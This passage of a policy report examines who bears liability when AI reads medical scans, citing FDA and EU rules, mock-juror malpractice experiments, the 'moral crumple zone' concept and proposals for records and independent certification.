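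Whichever limit it chooses, the service needs enough practised readers to take over the AI's cases on the day it stops using the AI. If it has cut its staff to match the work the AI saves, it may be unable to stop when its own rule requires it.

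## Who answers for the result

If a hospital keeps using an AI system it should have stopped using, the hospital, the clinician who handled the case and the company that made the system may each have to answer for the resulting harm. Regulators decide what the AI may do, but they seldom pay compensation. The party a court holds liable is not always the one that had the best chance of preventing the harm.

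### Three ways a patient can come to harm

| What happens | Who could have prevented it | Who is most likely to face a claim |
|---|---|---|
| The AI clears a scan that shows disease, and no human reads it | The maker, through training and testing; the programme, through its threshold and its audits | The programme and the maker |
| An expert overrules a correct AI finding | The expert; the programme, by giving the expert better information | The expert and their employer |
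| An expert signs an AI draft that contains an error | The expert; the maker; the hospital, by allowing time to check | The expert and their employer, and possibly the maker |

When the AI clears a scan alone, a court has no doctor's reading to examine. In the German study PRAIM, radiologists found a cancer in about one in 7,700 of the examinations that Vara's software had tagged as normal. If nobody had read those examinations, the women with these cancers would have received a clear result.

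An AI with a sensitivity of 90% misses one cancer in ten even when it works exactly as its maker describes, so a missed cancer doesn't prove that the AI was defective or the screening programme careless. A woman whose cancer was missed would have a stronger claim if the cancer was obvious in the images, or if the programme had ignored a sudden change in the share of women the AI flagged.

An expert who overrules the AI has the last chance to prevent harm, but it can be hard to say whether the AI's finding was correct. The London reviewers overruled the AI's recommendation to recall some women who had cancer. In over a third of these cases, the AI had marked only the wrong areas, so the reviewers were right about every area it marked. A court that learned only that the AI had recommended recall would be misled.

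An expert who signs a draft report takes responsibility for all of it, including what it leaves out. The hospital also has some control over how carefully drafts are checked, because it decides how many reports it expects in a day. If it counts on drafts to halve reporting time, it limits how much checking experts can do.

### What American regulators let AI do alone

The FDA classifies imaging software by its intended use, and most types leave the reading to a doctor.

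| Type of software | What it does | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification | Alerts clinicians to urgent scans | Reading every scan |
| Detection | Marks possible abnormalities | Reading every scan |
| Diagnostic aid for suspected cancer | Helps to judge how suspicious a lesion is | The diagnosis |
| Retinal diagnosis (IDx-DR) | Gives a screening result | Follow-up of positive results |

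The FDA's *Product Classification* limits triage software to putting urgent images first and notifying clinicians. Under the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, the software does not mark a location in the image or remove any case from the reading queue. A rule that clears low-risk mammograms without a human reader, like the one in the Spanish AITIC trial, therefore falls outside this category. Detection software is similarly "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist", according to the FDA, quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*.

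IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, was the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. It checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. If the images are good enough, it recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician. Clinics that don't normally provide eye care can therefore use it.

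This design limits the damage from an error. The device is used to answer one question about one disease, a specialist sees everyone with a positive result, and a patient whose disease it misses should have another test within a year. In the English breast screening programme, a woman with cancer whom an AI wrongly cleared would wait three years for her next screening.

The FDA's risk classes do not separate autonomous devices from aids. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* puts the device in Class II, the middle of three classes, which also includes triage software. The two differ in their intended use, and therefore in the evidence the maker has to provide.

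In April 2026 the FDA refused a request from the company Harrison.ai to conditionally exempt four types of radiology software from review before sale. The company argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made such software less safe, because they look at the images themselves. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency rejected this argument because a doctor often doesn't know the true diagnosis until after the software has contributed to a wrong one. In mammography, it may take a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one.

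The FDA also had evidence from its own files. It had initially put on hold every application that it cleared over several years for one type of detection or diagnosis software, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers already had an authorised product. The FDA was therefore unwilling to accept either past clearance or a radiologist's presence as a substitute for checking each new device.

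In AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, the researcher Bill Lotter says that software analysing images directly remains a regulated device. The updated guidance may leave more room for software that only summarises findings a radiologist has already made. The systems that draft reports from images are still going through review. Harrison.ai's drafting software received the FDA's breakthrough designation in November 2026, five months after Aidoc's, according to the company release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reports that Aidoc's version is meant to cover more than 100 findings, so the person signing the draft has a lot to check.

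### Autonomous reporting in Europe

In the European Union, the maker of a higher-risk device needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The device can then carry the CE mark and go on sale.

ChestLink, a system from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received such a certificate for reporting normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. ChestLink is in Class IIb, the second highest of four risk classes. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* states that the certificate gave it access to 32 European markets. The company called ChestLink the first approved system to diagnose autonomously from medical images, although the FDA had already authorised IDx-DR to do so from retinal images.

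In September 2026, Vara announced the first certificate of this kind for breast screening. Constantin (2026) explains in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the AI may report the examinations it classifies as clearly normal, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate, also in Class IIb, covers organised screening and excludes women with symptoms.

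Vara's main study, PRAIM, offers only indirect support because, as Constantin points out, it tested a different way of working. Radiologists in PRAIM still read the examinations tagged as normal, so the study shows what they found in those examinations, but not how a service performs once radiologists stop reading them.

Vara attributes the certificate largely to its monitoring system, ATMON, which tracks each site's operating point, equipment, cancer detection and recall rate, and returns the site to full human reading when the figures leave set limits. It can protect women screened after a fault appears, but it can't identify a woman whose cancer the AI has just missed. It may also take a long time to detect a small rise in missed cancers, for the same reasons that audits are slow.

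A certificate also doesn't oblige anyone to use the product. Vara doesn't expect immediate adoption, and national screening guidelines may still require human readers. A programme that changes its guidelines to allow autonomous reporting shares responsibility for the decision.

### What the EU will require of makers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act adds to the duties in medical device law. It treats AI in devices that need a notified body's assessment as high-risk. This category includes most diagnostic imaging software. Under Article 14, the maker must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its result, and stop it.

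Article 26 sets the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. It must:

- follow the maker's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor how the system works, and suspend it if it appears to pose a risk;
- report serious incidents;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

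These articles don't require a person to review every case. Vara's post describes the obligation as keeping a human "on the loop" and relies on ATMON to meet it. This reading is defensible because the Act requires oversight suited to the risk, with confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identifications. But watching monthly figures for a whole site is a very different kind of control from being able to stop a wrong result before the patient receives it.

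None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. According to Cooley, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them.

| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

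Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, including Articles 14 and 26. Until August 2028, a hospital's duties to oversee AI come mainly from medical device law, national health law and its ordinary duty of care.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set one day earlier than the original text did. Older products stay under the previous rules, so the date a version of an AI reached the market may determine which law governs a claim.

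The directive makes the manufacturer strictly liable. A patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that strict liability now clearly extends to stand-alone software. Taylor Wessing explains that courts can also order a company to disclose evidence once the patient has made a plausible case. This matters when only the maker knows how the model works.

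Under Article 13 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), somebody else's mistake does not reduce the maker's liability to the patient, even if it contributed to the harm. If a defective AI omits a tumour from a draft and a radiologist fails to notice, the patient can still claim in full from the maker, which may then try to recover part of the money from the hospital.

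Proving a defect will still be difficult. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect software to find every cancer. National law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it.

### Malpractice law and the mock jurors

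In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care and so caused them harm. The standard is roughly what a competent doctor in the same field would have done. A hospital is usually liable for its employees and can also be liable for its own choices, such as buying an unsuitable system. The system's maker faces product liability claims, and clearance through the FDA's usual route has not generally protected makers from these claims since the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr*.

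Courts have almost no precedents for dividing responsibility when AI contributes to a diagnosis. *Intersection of artificial intelligence and medicine* argues that hospitals, doctors, manufacturers and patients therefore can't predict who will be liable. Most malpractice cases also settle out of court, so disputes rarely lead to a public ruling.

Researchers at Brown University, Seton Hall University and Penn State studied mock jurors instead. In their 2025 experiment, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist being sued for missing a finding. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the two cases as bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Each participant read one of five versions, one of which did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI had either found the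 abnormality or missed it too, and participants either were or were not told its error rate.

A second experiment, published in March 2026, used the brain case again with 282 new participants. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent brain damage, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). In one version, the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it; in the other, both before and after seeing the AI's result. The table gives the results for the brain case from both experiments.

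| Situation | Jurors siding against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% |
| AI flagged the bleeding (2025) | 72.9% |
| AI flagged it first, and the radiologist read the scan once (2026) | 74.7% |
| Radiologist read the scan before and after the AI's flag (2026) | 52.9% |

The 2025 figure for the AI's flag comes from AZmed, which sells radiology AI. The other figures come from AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* In the 2026 experiment, reading the scan twice lowered the share by 22 percentage points. With about 140 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33 points. The comparison with the group without AI is weaker because those participants were in the earlier experiment.

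These results are awkward for AI-first work because jurors were harshest on the version in which the AI analyses the scan and an expert then reviews it. However, the radiologist in the other version did more work, as well as working in a different order, so jurors may have rewarded the extra care. A version with two readings after the flag could have separated these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

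The mock jurors each read a short description alone. They heard no expert witnesses, received no judge's instructions and didn't have to agree with anyone, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists would lose in court. The differences between versions are more informative, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to them.

### The incentive to follow the AI

The same team found that jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist for missing a finding that the AI also missed than for missing one the AI had flagged. Agreeing with the AI is therefore safer for the radiologist whether or not it flags something. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this harms patients through needless tests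 and anxiety.

If the London reviewers had accepted every AI recall they overruled, there would have been about 25 false recalls for each woman with cancer. A reviewer who thinks only of lawsuits would accept them all, because a dismissed cancer may lead to a claim and a false recall rarely does. The London reviewers were judging past cases and didn't have to worry about lawsuits, so reviewers in a live service might overrule the AI less often.

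A juror sees the one flag that the radiologist wrongly dismissed, but none of those the radiologist was right to dismiss. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants in the 2025 experiment judged radiologists who had disagreed with the AI less harshly when they were told its error rates. This information may help because dismissing an alarm looks much less careless if most of the AI's alarms are false.

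Radiologists might also reduce their legal risk by reading each scan before they see the AI's result, but this uses time the AI was supposed to save. A hospital that wants to save that time and leaves the legal risk with its radiologists should expect them to follow the AI more than the evidence justifies.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human closest to an automated system can protect the technology and the organisations behind it by absorbing the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

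One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice doing so. They made serious mistakes, and many accounts of the crash focused on those mistakes. She argues that automation had changed what the pilots could see, practise and control, while ideas about who was responsible had stayed the same.

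Her argument applies to medicine when the AI or its designers have taken over much of the control, a human remains formally in charge, and people judge the outcome by that human's last action. Blame then falls on someone who could do little to prevent the error, and the people who could improve the system have less reason to do so.

How well Elish's description fits a radiologist depends on the case. The radiologist in the mock trial had the scan, the AI's warning and the authority to decide, so holding that person responsible seems reasonable. The London reviewers had less control, because the system did not show them how strong a flag was. A radiologist who signs drafts all day under a demanding quota fits the description better still. The FDA's answer to Harrison.ai also supports Elish's view, since the agency did not believe that a doctor looking at the images would reliably notice faulty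 software.

Defenders of the arrangement usually reply that a named, responsible human protects patients. A doctor whose licence is at stake has a strong reason to check, and an injured patient has somebody to question and, if necessary, sue. Without that doctor, the patient may face a software company and a dispute over whether a model was defective. These advantages are real, but the threat of blame prevents errors only when the doctor can detect them. Otherwise, it mainly encourages the doctor to recall more people for further tests.

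It would be fairer to keep a named person responsible, but only for what they control. A radiologist can answer for a reading they had the time and information to do properly. The head of a screening programme can answer for the threshold, the audits and the decision to leave some scans unread. Similarly, Article 13 of the EU directive prevents a maker from using the radiologist's mistake to reduce what it owes the patient.

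### When the maker accepts liability

The maker of an autonomous device can openly accept responsibility for the result. IDx-DR's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, said it would take liability for the device's diagnoses and carry malpractice insurance. Since 2019 the American Medical Association has held that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses.

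The company's promise to pay for the device's errors gives it a direct financial reason to prevent them and protects a family doctor who has no training in reading retinal images. This arrangement suits a device with a narrow task and only two possible results. A clinic would still be responsible if it used the device on the wrong patients or failed to arrange a referral. The promise is also limited by how much the company's insurance will pay.

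Makers of assistive software have little reason to offer the same terms, because a doctor reviews the software's output before it affects the patient. If a hospital's radiologists accept nearly all of that output in practice, the maker gets many of the benefits of autonomy while the doctors keep most of the risk. Vara's post about its certificate describes the monitoring in detail but does not discuss who would compensate a woman whose cancer the AI had missed. A programme should settle that in its contract before it removes the human reader.

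### What patients want and what they learn

In a survey of 922 Dutch women that Yfke Ongena and colleagues published in 2021, 77.8% agreed that a human must check an AI's reading of a mammogram. Opinions about liability were much less settled. Respondents most often chose "neither agree nor disagree" when asked whether the developer was responsible for an error, and again when asked whether the radiologist was. AI has improved a great deal since then, and attitudes may have changed.

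European patients may not learn that an AI read their scan. The AI Act requires deployers to inform people about decisions that involve certain stand-alone high-risk systems, but this duty doesn't generally extend to AI in medical devices. California requires a notice when a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, but exempts messages that a licensed professional has reviewed, even if the review lasted only a few seconds.

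A woman has a stronger interest in knowing beforehand if no human will read her scan, because she could choose something else if the programme offers it. In the earlier triage example, having the AI clear 60% of 10,000 examinations cut the human readings from 20,000 to 8,000. If 10% of the women ask for two human readers, the total rises to 9,200, which still saves more than half the work. If 77.8% asked, it would rise to about 17,300, eliminating most of the saving. Few people opt out of a default, so offering the choice would probably add far fewer readings than the survey suggests.

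### What the records must show

Whether anyone can establish who was at fault depends on what the hospital stored at the time.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The AI's output exactly as displayed, with its marks | Did the AI point to the disease or to a harmless spot? |
| The software version and operating point | Was the system working as the maker intended? |
| When the result arrived and when the expert opened it | Had the expert seen it before deciding? |
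| The expert's opinion before seeing the result, if there was one | Did the expert judge the case independently? |
| The reason for overruling the AI | Was the decision reasonable on the evidence available? |
| The original draft and the signed report | Who introduced the error, and what did the expert change? |

The times matter because, judging by the mock jurors, a radiologist who read the scan before the AI's flag appeared has a better defence, but only if the record can prove the order. Recording a reason need not take long. The senior readers in the GEMINI evaluation gave reasons for dismissing flags, and most of their reviews lasted less than 30 seconds.

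The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short to establish who is responsible for a missed cancer. The cancer may not appear for three years, and the Product Liability Directive allows claims for ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 when an injury is slow to emerge. A screening programme would need to keep its records for at least as long as a patient can sue.

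Some doctors may fear that such records will help the other side in a lawsuit, and a single dismissed flag certainly could. A complete set also shows the decisions that were right. In London, 96% of the AI recalls that reviewers overruled were for women without cancer. A hospital that stored only the cases that led to complaints could not show this.

### Independent clinical certification

Rajpurkar and Topol, who proposed separate roles for doctors and AI, think that approval by a regulator is not enough and suggest adding a clinical certification pathway. Rajpurkar told RSNA that the FDA should keep overseeing safety, but that certification requires understanding how a system fits into real clinical work, which goes beyond a regulator's traditional role. He suggested independent bodies that combine clinical, technical and practical experience.

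The proposal addresses a gap. A regulator can establish that software detects cancer accurately in a test, but the result for patients also depends on the threshold, the order of reading, the display and the people who settle disagreements. A certifier could test the whole arrangement, including what happens when the AI is wrong or its result never arrives. A hospital would then have a better defence if it followed the certified arrangement, and would find it harder to blame the radiologist if it didn't.

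Certifying every combination of software, equipment and staff would be expensive, however, and a certificate could soon be out of date, because a new version of the AI or an upgrade to an X-ray machine can change the results within weeks. Certification would therefore have to continue after the system goes into use, and a site that crossed set limits would have to return to human reading, much as with the ATMON monitor. Vara runs ATMON itself and loses business when a site stops using autonomous triage, so an independent body would be better placed to set the limits and check the data.
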